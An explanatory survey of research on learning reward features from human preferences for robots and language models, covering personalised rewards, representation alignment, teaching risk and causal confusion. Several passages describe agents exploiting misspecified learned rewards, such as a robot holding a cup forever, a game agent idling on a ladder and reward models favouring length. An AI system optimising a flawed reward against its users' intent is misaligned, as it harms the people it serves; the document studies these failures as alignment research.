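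This safeguard works when the model is uncertain about a preference. If the model assigns 90% probability to "avoid electronics", the robot proceeds without asking, even for the owner with the old phone. The probabilities describe people in general, so the robot is least likely to ask someone about a preference on which she differs from most people.

Some preferences are also hard to put into words. The owner can tell the robot to keep away from her, but she is unlikely to describe an ellipse that extends further in front of her than at her sides. She can show the robot where her discomfort ends by stopping a feature trace there. If she gives only a sentence, the language model has to pick a distance, and the FLEX example suggests 0.4 metres. If she then types "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the request for more distance because it uses language only to choose features.

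## Can features learned from many people serve a new person?

A company that sells robot arms could learn about preferences in general by asking many owners to compare trajectories, much as a language model learns about them from text. If the owners care about the same aspects of the task and differ mainly in how much weight they give each, the company can learn the features once from everyone's answers. A new owner then only has to give enough answers to fit their own weights.

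Suppose the company has learned three features, closeness to the laptop, length and height, and ships every arm with the average owner's weights, θ = (−1, −1, −0.5). A new owner drinks from a cup with a lid and is usually in a hurry. The robot shows him the two coffee routes at the same height, and he picks the one over the laptop. It has closeness and length totals of (2, 4), against (0, 5) for the detour, so the shipped weights gave his choice a probability P of only 0.27. One gradient step with α = 0.5 gives

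θ ← θ + α(1 − P)(Φ of his choice − Φ of the other) = (−1, −1, −0.5) + 0.5 × 0.73 × (2, −1, 0) = (−0.27, −1.37, −0.5).

His choice now has a probability of 0.70, and the robot still computes closeness correctly if he moves the laptop.

Fitting a whole network to him would be much harder. A reward network with 36 inputs and two layers of 64 units, the size FERL uses for a single feature, has 6,593 parameters. His answer could change thousands of them at once, and nothing would confine the change to laptops. The parameter count exaggerates the difference, because many settings of a network produce the same behaviour. But if each of the three weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, five well-chosen answers could in principle distinguish all 27 combinations.

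### Learning the features from many raters

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to large language models. Developers commonly train these models with a reward fitted to people's comparisons of two responses, usually without accounting for who made each comparison. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, always giving the more popular one disappoints 49% of people every time, while mixing the two in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time.

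The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, gives each person h a separate reward for a response y to a prompt x:

r_h(x, y) = w_hᵀφ(x, y).

The features φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights w_h belong to the individual. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons from many raters and record an anonymous identifier with each one.
2. Train the feature network and every rater's weights together, so that the noisily rational model gives the raters' choices a high probability.
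3. For a newcomer, freeze the network and fit only a new set of weights to his comparisons.

The third step is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima and works with little data. As with similarity questions, people don't have to name any features.

The second step learns features and weights together, but one person's answers don't determine both. Answers from many raters help because the same features have to explain all of them, but this only works if the number of features is limited. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the model can learn a separate reward for each rater, leaving few shared features that are useful for a new person.

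### More answers or more raters?

Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on how far a reward model's average loss on the training data can lie from its average loss over the whole population. For m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

[g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ).

A measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per rater shrink only the part with A. The part with B shrinks only when more people take part. With δ = 0.05 and illustrative values of A = 0.04 and B = 0.01, on a scale where the loss runs from 0 to 1, the bound comes to:

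| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different rater. The reward-feature model, however, needs enough comparisons from each rater to constrain that rater's weights. If a rater makes only one comparison, some set of weights will fit it under almost any features, so it gives the network no information about which features are right. Once each rater's weights are constrained, it is better to collect further comparisons from new raters.

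The formula applies to a model fixed in advance. A second version covers the model that training selects and adds a term that grows slowly with the variety of models available. Both versions assume that new people come from the same population as the raters.

### Tests with 500 newcomers

Barreto and colleagues simulated people so that they could control how much those people disagreed. They wrote 13 simple features of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different people. The reward-feature model had to learn its own features, without being given these 13, from the choices of 60 raters on a dataset of 60,829 response pairs. It started from Gemma 1.1, a small language model with two billion parameters.

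The researchers then fitted weights for 500 people who had not been raters and tested how often the model predicted their choices. These are the results with 32 learned features:

| Comparisons from each newcomer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (one reward for everybody) | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Ten comparisons from a new person were enough to beat the common reward, and 30 gave most of the gain, although the margin of error at 30 was about eight points. With five or fewer, the common reward worked better. Starting from the raters' average weights, as in the coffee example, might avoid this problem.

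The researchers also refitted the common reward model's last layer to each new person. With ten comparisons this reached only 62.9%, and they conclude that features learned without telling raters apart don't capture how people differ. That may be right, but the common model had 1,024 features, so the refit had to estimate 32 times as many weights from the same ten comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when the researchers put ten of a person's comparisons in the prompt. Newer models might do better, and a taste for adverbs is an unusual preference to have to infer.

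A further test used the personal reward and the common reward to pick from up to 40 responses to the same prompt. The simulated newcomers preferred the response picked with the personal reward, and its lead grew with the number of responses.

In another experiment, raters and newcomers came from populations with different tastes. The mismatch hurt both models, but it hurt the common reward much more. This is encouraging for newcomers who weigh familiar features in an unusual way. But every newcomer cared about the same 13 features as the raters, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a newcomer cares about a feature that the raters don't.

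### An encoder trained without anyone's labels

In the reward-feature model, the raters' choices determine the features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead learn a shared description of the robot's behaviour before they use any preferences. Their method, PREC, is intended for products such as powered exoskeletons. American regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, and repeating these for every user's personal policy would be expensive. PREC therefore produces a small number of policies, each for a group of similar users.

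The first stage pools everyone's trajectories without the labels. A network called an *encoder* turns each state and action into 128 numbers. The researchers train it so that a second network can use these numbers to predict how the state will change in the next step. They then freeze the encoder. Because its training used no labels, mistakes in people's labels can't distort it.

The second stage uses labels of "good" or "bad" that each user has given to short stretches of behaviour. Every group has a *decoder*, a small network that turns the encoder's output into a reward. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

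1. Assign each user to the group whose decoder best explains that user's labels.
2. Retrain each decoder on its members' labels, with everybody else's labels counting 5% as much.

The 5% keeps a decoder from overfitting when its group has only a few members. Finally, reinforcement learning produces one policy per group.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 simulated users, who gave 50 or 100 labels each. The users weighed three aspects of movement differently, such as stability, regular gait and saving energy. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 out of a maximum of 1 on a standard measure of how well the groups separate users with different weights. The best competing method scored 0.27, even though it could use the three true features. With two groups, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 for PREC and 0.62 for the best competing method.

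When the labels had no errors, policies for three or five groups satisfied users better on average than a single policy or a personal policy for each user, on all four robots. This largely held after Kim and colleagues corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. But the advantage over personal policies depends on data being scarce. On the one robot where they varied the number of labels, personal policies gave the highest average satisfaction once each user had supplied 500 labels.

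They also measured the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users, which an overall average can hide. The following figures average the versions with two, three and five groups:

| Simulated robot | All users | Worst-off 30% |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 |

When labels were error-free, PREC with three or five groups did better for the worst-off users than the competing methods, but on the Ant those users still got little of what they wanted. Some of that shortfall may be due to the robot, if no available policy could have satisfied them.

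All 30 users contributed labels to the decoders, so Kim and colleagues didn't test the method on a new person. In principle, a new person would be easy to serve, since the robot would only have to find which of a few decoders best predicts their labels.

The encoder may also be less suited to the coffee task. The simulated users cared about how the robot moved, and predicting movement preserves that kind of information. A stationary laptop doesn't affect how the arm moves, so its position doesn't help predict the next state, and the encoder could discard it even if every owner cared about it.

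### Chosen features for two audiences

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses the same features for different audiences without learning them from anyone's preferences. Its method, PARED, infers a reward for a language model from demonstrations, in this case example responses to prompts. The researchers chose eight features beforehand: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five numbers describing the mix of topics, and the response's length. A topic model derives the five topics from the text, but the researchers chose to use topics as features.

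PARED trains one classifier for adults and one for children to tell demonstrations from the language model's own responses, much like the discriminator in adversarial IRL. Each classifier uses only the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, and learns its own weights for these 44 terms. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. A single language model learns to answer both audiences.

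The demonstrations were 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, which the researchers had instructed to write for an adult or a child. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to imitate these responses, and then optimised it for the PARED rewards. Another language model judged the results against the original Qwen model:

| Training | Wins for adults | Wins for children | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
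| Imitation only | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED only | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

Adding PARED to imitation helped both audiences. With Gemma 3-4B in place of Qwen, almost all of the gain was for children, and simply maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores worked better overall than PARED (75.9% against 61.8%).

Named features made one failure easy to diagnose. When the researchers trained the classifiers once and then left them fixed, the weights on length were positive for both audiences, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), compared with 532 in the demonstrations. Retraining the classifiers as the model changed kept responses near 648 tokens. Even with the classifiers retrained throughout, leaving out the length feature raised the overall win rate from 72.1% to 84.6% when training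 started from the original Qwen model.

Wiliński and colleagues don't claim that PARED infers individual preferences or works for groups it wasn't trained on. A third audience would need its own demonstrations. They also acknowledge that PARED can't recover anything in the demonstrations that the chosen features don't capture.

### Concerns that few people share

Learning the features from people doesn't remove this limit, because a concern has to be common enough among the raters to become a feature. Suppose one owner in a hundred keeps a parrot that panics when the arm passes its cage. A random sample of 60 raters has a 55% chance of including no such owner.

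Even if a parrot owner is among the raters, a feature for the parrot has to compete with other features for room in the model. Suppose 100 raters make 30 comparisons each, and a useful feature raises the predicted probability of a rater's choice from 0.50 to 0.88, which lowers the loss by 0.57 per comparison. A feature for closeness to the cage helps with the parrot owner's 30 comparisons and lowers the total loss by 30 × 0.57 = 17. A feature that matters to every rater, but only in one comparison out of twenty, helps with 150 comparisons and lowers the total loss by 85. If the model has room for only one more feature, training will favour the second.

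Allowing for both only partly solves the problem. The network would have to learn what closeness to the cage means from one person's 30 answers, which is similar to the original problem of learning a reward from raw state. Extra features also add more weights to fit for each new person.

The next parrot owner then has no weight to adjust for closeness to the cage, because that feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues describe any finite feature set as a truncation of the unlimited collection of functions that a full reward could use. If the cage is near the laptop, fitting the weights may make things worse by attributing the owner's choices to unusual concern for the laptop.

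The error bound guarantees little for any one new person because it applies to the average loss over the population. If losses range from 0 to 1, failing completely for 1% of people adds at most 0.01 to that average. Barreto and colleagues hope that personal rewards will represent minority views better than one common reward. Their results support this for people who give unusual weights to shared features, but nobody in their simulations had a concern that the others lacked.

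In the experiment that came closest to testing real people, the researchers used publicly available reward models, each trained on human judgements, as stand-ins for users. They trained on all but one of these models and treated the last as the newcomer, using eight models on one dataset and ten on another. With 50 comparisons from the newcomer, the reward-feature model matched or beat the common reward in most cases. But because the models agreed so often, the researchers had removed every comparison on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. This also removed the cases where the newcomer alone disagreed with the majority.

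There is some evidence that real people differ in more than the weights they put on shared features. Katz and colleagues suggest that a more expressive feature set may be needed to tell individual drivers' preferences apart, and their drivers' best trajectories did differ more once each reward had its own learned feature. In the stove study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, one participant wanted a fixed circle, and no weight on a shared distance feature could turn that into a distance that grows with the heat.

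Shared features are still a sensible starting point for a new owner, since they cover the common concerns and require only a few dozen answers from him. If the fitted weights explain his later corrections poorly, he can use feature traces to teach the robot about the parrot's cage, and the company doesn't have to change anybody else's features.

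## How can anyone know that the features capture what a person cares about?

A parrot's owner might teach a robot a feature she calls "closeness to the cage", which the robot represents with a neural network. The network may respond to something else, such as closeness to the end of the room where the cage stands, and she can't find out by inspecting it. The robot also doesn't know which aspects of the scene she uses to judge its behaviour, because it can't observe her thinking.

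### A definition of alignment

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, treat this as a problem in its own right. They write φ_H for the person's representation, meaning the task-relevant quantities she extracts from what she sees, and φ_R for the robot's. *Representation alignment* is the degree to which the two match. Writing s for a situation that both observe, the score is

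ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ dim(φ_R).

The matrix F combines the robot's features into weighted sums that match the person's features as closely as possible. The sum in the formula covers all situations, and the last term subtracts λ for each number in the robot's representation.

The formula follows from requirements that Bobu and colleagues set for a good representation. The representation should capture every relevant aspect of the task, which the squared error measures, and leave out irrelevant ones, which the penalty on size encourages. The person should also be able to teach it with little effort. F allows only weighted sums because a more flexible translation would need many labelled examples. Finally, people should be able to understand the representation. The formula has no term for this because a robot that can translate its features into the person's can show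 her examples labelled with her own features.

Suppose the owner cares only about closeness, which is 1 if the hand and the laptop are on the same side of the table and 0 otherwise. The raw state has two numbers, one for the hand and one for the laptop, each 1 for left and 0 for right. With λ = 0.1, the scores are:

| Robot's features | Error with the laptop on the left | Error over all four situations | Alignment score |
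|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Closeness and an irrelevant feature | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Raw positions of hand and laptop | 0 | 1.33 | −1.53 |
| Hand on the left | 0 | 1.50 | −1.60 |

When the laptop stays on the left, every representation in the table fits perfectly. The raw positions are enough to compute closeness, but no weighted sum of them equals it.

Calculating the score requires knowing φ_H. In experiments, researchers usually write down the true features themselves, and Bobu and colleagues offer no practical way to solve the full problem. *What Matters to You?* (2023) instead defines alignment by whether the robot and the person agree on which videos in a triplet are more alike, as in similarity questions. Either way, alignment is a matter of degree, as *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) stresses.

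Bobu and colleagues also reviewed over 100 papers and graded the common types of representation:

| Representation | Does it contain what matters? | Can the robot easily recover the person's features? | Can people interpret it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | Yes, if the sensors record it | No | No |
| Feature set, hand-made or taught | Perhaps not, but a person can add what is missing | Yes, if the set is complete and small | Yes |
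| Embedding learned without human supervision | Perhaps not | Only if it happens to hold the right information | Perhaps the designer can |
| Embedding learned with human supervision | More likely | Only if it holds the right information | Perhaps the designer can |

Hand-made and taught features share a row because they have the same structure, but they differ in who thinks of each feature and when. The grades are mostly judgements, since few papers measure alignment. One that does found up to 60% better alignment for an embedding trained with human task data than for raw observations. Bobu and colleagues also count the FERL experiments as measuring alignment. In those experiments, taught features cut the error to about a third, though the advantage disappeared with noisy features from novices. But FERL's measure compared rewards, so it reflects errors in the weights as well as in the features.

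### How much harm can a mismatch do?

The alignment score counts an error in a feature the owner barely notices as heavily as an error in the one she cares about most. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, proposed a measure that takes the reward weights into account. The true reward is θᵀφ(s), with θ scaled to length one. The robot receives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or blend them. The *teaching risk* is

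ρ(A; θ) = max θᵀv, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Here v is a change in the true features that the robot can't perceive. The risk is the largest effect such a change can have on the true reward when its length is at most one.

Suppose the reward depends on closeness to the laptop and path length, with weights θ = (−0.8, −0.6). If the robot perceives only length, then A = (0, 1), and the changes it can't perceive have the form v = (x, 0). They change the reward by −0.8x, which is largest at x = −1, so the risk is 0.8. The risk is 0.6 if the robot perceives only closeness and 0 if it perceives both.

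If the robot's behaviour matches the owner's in everything the robot perceives, its true reward differs from hers by at most ρ times the distance between their feature totals. For example, a robot that perceives only length can't distinguish a detour with totals (0, 5) from an equally long path over the laptop with totals (2, 5). Their true rewards are −3 and −4.6, and the gap of 1.6 is exactly ρ (0.8) times the distance (2). For an owner in a hurry, with weights of (−0.1, −0.995), the risk ρ is 0.1, and the same mistake lowers the true reward by only 0.2.

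If the match is only approximate, with an error below ε, the general bound is

gap < ε/σ(A) + ρ × (largest distance between the totals of any two behaviours),

where σ(A) measures how far A shrinks the changes the robot does perceive. The bound assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the true features and that the robot's features are weighted sums of them too. Calculating it also requires θ, which is what the robot is trying to learn. The teaching risk therefore explains when a mismatch is dangerous, but a robot can't use it as an alarm.

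Haug and colleagues tested the idea in grid worlds with 100 true features, where the learner saw only random mixtures of them. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but learners with fairly high risk often did well, so the bound is pessimistic. They also let a teacher add one feature at a time. Choosing the feature that reduced the risk most worked better than choosing at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner's training for every candidate. In a small world with a few valuable cells and obstacles, the teacher usually chose a feature for one of these first.

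### Features that fit by accident

*CIVIL* (2025) points out that a robot learning to make coffee may learn to track a bowl instead of the cup if the cup always stands next to the bowl. Teaching features separately doesn't rule this out. Bobu and colleagues had to narrow the inputs of FERL's networks, using their own knowledge of what could matter.

*Causal confusion* is the general failure in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the preferred behaviour but isn't the reason for the preference. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied this failure in three simulated tasks. They used a program to label 52,326 comparisons between trajectories according to the ground-truth reward, trained reward networks on these comparisons, and then trained robots on the learned rewards.

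| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the failing behaviour than to the successful one, so the rewards were at fault. In the feeding task, the network had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value. The true reward might be −20 with the spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 with the spoon 10 cm behind it. The signed version gives −20, 0 and +10, so the robot tries to move the spoon behind the person's head. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where the two functions agree.

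Feature traces could lead to the same mistake. If the owner always moves the arm away from the laptop to the right, a function that rises from right to left fits every trace, but it keeps rising to the left of the laptop.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because there the learned reward depended on a relevant input in the wrong way. Masking inputs can therefore fix some spurious correlations, while others need more varied data. When information about the food, which is relevant, was removed from the reward network's inputs, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited inputs succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so those inputs were enough for doing the task but not for learning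 its reward.

The scratching task provides some of the best evidence for supplying features. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, some movement since the last contact, and limited force. Networks didn't learn this combination even with more data, more parameters and perfect preferences. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. But they computed that input with an exact formula, and a network learning the feature from a person would still have to learn the combination.

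Later work produced the same failure with camera images. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward for picking up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always red during training. The reward was correct on 83.3% of ordinary test pairs, but on only 16.7% after the researchers swapped the colours. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had mostly learned to reward picking up the red cube. Reward models for language models can rely on response length and style in the same way, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026).

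As a remedy, Hwang and colleagues propose attaching a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of trajectory embeddings. Training then makes the part of the embedding along that direction account for the choice. A stricter version also discourages the rest of the embedding from producing different rewards for the two options. When trained on four tasks, the stricter version reached 96.0% accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task, compared with 53.3% for a network trained on the same tasks without reasons.

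The four tasks also helped, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, while the reason stayed the same. If it had been red in all four, the training loss would not have prevented the direction for "larger" from encoding colour. Programs generated every preference and reason, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with the reasons people give.

### Concerns that people can't easily teach

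Some concerns, such as comfort, are hard to teach with feature traces. The owner's comfort near the arm may depend on its distance, its speed, its noise and whether she saw it coming. FERL's features depend only on the current state, so they can't represent surprise, which depends on what happened before. If she moves the arm away but speeds it up, she may not be able to tell whether her discomfort falls steadily, as a trace requires.

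She could teach the parts of comfort one by one if she knew what they were. Otherwise, she could watch pairs of movements and pick the more comfortable one in each pair, and the network would have to learn the parts from her choices. But if comfort is most of what she wants from the robot, the network is again learning a reward from raw state.

People may also have concerns they have never put into words and may notice only when a robot violates them. The studies of feature traces and similarity questions provide little evidence about such concerns, because the researchers told participants about the features beforehand.

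The person's representation can also be incomplete. The robot's camera might detect a loose cable behind the laptop that the owner can't see. The alignment score uses her representation as the target, so adding a feature for the cable would lower the robot's score even if it prevented an accident. Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot may have useful information that the person lacks, and suggest that it could show the person labelled examples so that each learns from the other.

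### Correct features, wrong reward

Even with a perfect set of features, the learned reward can be wrong, because a person's choices reflect both what she wants for its own sake and what she thinks will lead to it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. Vegetables are a *terminal goal* in the first case and an *instrumental goal*, a means to health, in the second.

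Their mathematical example has three states, which could describe a robot that serves coffee. The reward is 0 while the robot waits for a cup and −1 while it holds one beside its owner's desk, where it is in her way. When it hands the cup over, the reward is M, here 100, and the robot then waits again. At each step of waiting, a new cup becomes available with probability ε, here 0.01. Once the robot has a cup, it can hand it over at the next step or keep holding it.

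A robot that always hands the cup over spends on average 100 steps waiting, one holding the cup and one handing it over, so its average reward per step is (−1 + 100)/102 = 0.97. Now suppose the robot learns the correct reward, except that holding a cup earns 5 instead of −1, because people preferred clips in which it held one.

| Behaviour | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
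| Hands over every cup | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Never picks up a cup | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up a cup and holds it forever | −1 | 5 |

The robot picks the worst behaviour in the table, although it can recognise all three states perfectly.

The *value* of a state includes the rewards that the robot can expect afterwards. Holding a cup is worth 97.1 more than waiting, nearly as much as handing it over (99.0 more), because the handover is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

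(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

With these numbers, a β of just over 2% is enough to make the robot hold the cup forever.

Their first theorem covers this three-state environment and assumes that the learned reward is exactly a mixture of reward and value. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, a robot that maximises the long-run average of the learned reward earns the worst possible average true reward, −1, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

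A second theorem shows how the conflation can arise. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and consider the value of where each step leads, while the algorithm assumes they consider only reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β = 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues don't prove that this happens in other environments, and they think their definition of conflation is too strict for real environments. They expect trouble where the robot can only rarely visit the most rewarding states but can stay in a state that is valuable as a step towards them. An earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* fits that description. The agent climbed a ladder on its way to a key and then stayed on the top rung, where it kept receiving learned reward.

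Reward shaping doesn't have this effect, because it rewards changes in h, so a robot that stays put gets no extra reward. Complete demonstrations should also carry less risk than short clips, because IRL models where each action leads. But a person can confuse means and ends when she chooses a feature. The owner wants the laptop to stay dry, and keeping the cup away is only a means to that. A robot that learns to value distance for its own sake will take the detour even when the cup is empty.

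### What would a check reveal?

After a lesson, the robot could recalculate its confidence in the push that prompted it. If confidence stays low, the new feature doesn't explain the push. Haug and colleagues give this test some theoretical support by proving that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the owner's best behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the robot can express. However, the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions this set has corners, and a behaviour at a corner can be optimal for many different rewards, so the robot can be confident and still lack a feature.

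Renewed confidence also doesn't rule out a spurious feature. If the laptop is on the left and the owner pushes the arm straight to the right, her push wastes no effort even if the feature is "being on the left." The robot can also be confident while confusing means with ends, since in the second theorem of Marklund and colleagues, a reward equal to the value fits people's choices perfectly. If confidence stays low, the owner's push may simply have been clumsy. Bobu and colleagues note that more data could average out such noise, but a robot in the middle of a task has no time to collect it.

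The robot could instead show the owner a map of the feature's values around the laptop. She would notice a peak in the wrong place if she can picture the feature. But a map with the laptop in its usual position looks the same whether the network has learned closeness to the laptop or closeness to that part of the table. To tell which it has learned, she needs at least one more map, with the laptop moved.

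Watching the robot's behaviour is easier, and it reveals errors that test accuracy does not show. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, an obvious failure. With noisy preferences, a network with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Compared with rewards learned from clean preferences, those learned from noisy ones were closer to the true reward on the training states but further from it on the states the robot visited while optimising them. It is therefore important to watch the robot after it has optimised the reward.

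Watching a robot's behaviour rarely shows why something went wrong, and good behaviour can come from a bad feature. In the FLEX experiments, the arm avoided a phone only because the phone lay where the laptop was. A short observation can also mislead, because a robot that will hold the cup forever looks, for the first few seconds, like one that is about to hand it over.

Another check is to train several networks on the same data and ask the person about situations where the networks' outputs differ. These differences show where the data don't determine the feature. The check fails if all the networks learn the same simple function, such as the hand's sideways position, because their outputs will then match but be wrong after the laptop moves.

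Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested using uncertainty to choose preference questions in small grid worlds. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Good trajectories end with the agent stopped at the goal, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. Their method keeps a distribution over networks, picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative, and places it in a complete ranking. It achieved an average return of 18.1, compared with 12.9 for ordinary preference learning and 7.3 for a standard way of choosing informative pairs. Each average comes from five runs, and Chen and colleagues don't consider the statistical evidence particularly strong. The method chooses from existing trajectories, so it can't get preferences about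 a situation that none of them contains.

Rearranging the scene is the most direct test for spurious correlations. Swapping the cubes' colours exposed an error that ordinary test pairs did not reveal, and moving the laptop would do the same for the coffee robot. But the tester has to think of what to change. Ten objects that can each stand in two places have 1,024 possible arrangements, and moving one object at a time would miss an error that appears only when two have moved. Somebody also has to judge what the robot should do in each new scene. If neither the tester nor the owner thinks of the parrot, they may approve a robot that frightens it.

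### Do the features have to match human concepts?

One could argue that the robot's features don't matter if it acts correctly in new situations. The teaching risk supports this view. A robot whose only feature is 0.8 × closeness + 0.6 × length has a teaching risk of exactly 0 for an owner with weights (−0.8, −0.6). It can satisfy her perfectly, but its alignment score would be poor because neither closeness nor length can be recovered from that feature. People's own concepts may also be incomplete, as with the hidden cable, so restricting a robot to them could make it less helpful.

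But suppose the owner is now in a hurry and her weights change to (−0.1, −0.995). The teaching risk of the blended feature jumps from 0 to 0.74, because the robot can't weigh closeness and length separately. A robot with closeness and length as separate features only needs new weights. This argument has some experimental support. In the simulations of similarity questions, embeddings trained on similarity judgements predicted new preferences better than embeddings trained on preferences for other rewards.

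Bobu and colleagues also argue that when features match human concepts, the robot needs less data for each new task, and people can understand and correct it. An owner who sees that the robot measures distance to the laptop can predict what it will do when the laptop moves, without testing every position. That prediction is only as good as the evidence that the feature really is distance, and this evidence also comes from a limited number of scenes.

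Correct behaviour is probably enough for a robot that does one fixed job in a place where engineers can test it thoroughly. In a home, objects move and the owner changes her mind, so nobody can test most of the situations the robot will meet. Features that match the owner's concepts are more useful there, though some of her concerns may not yet have a name.
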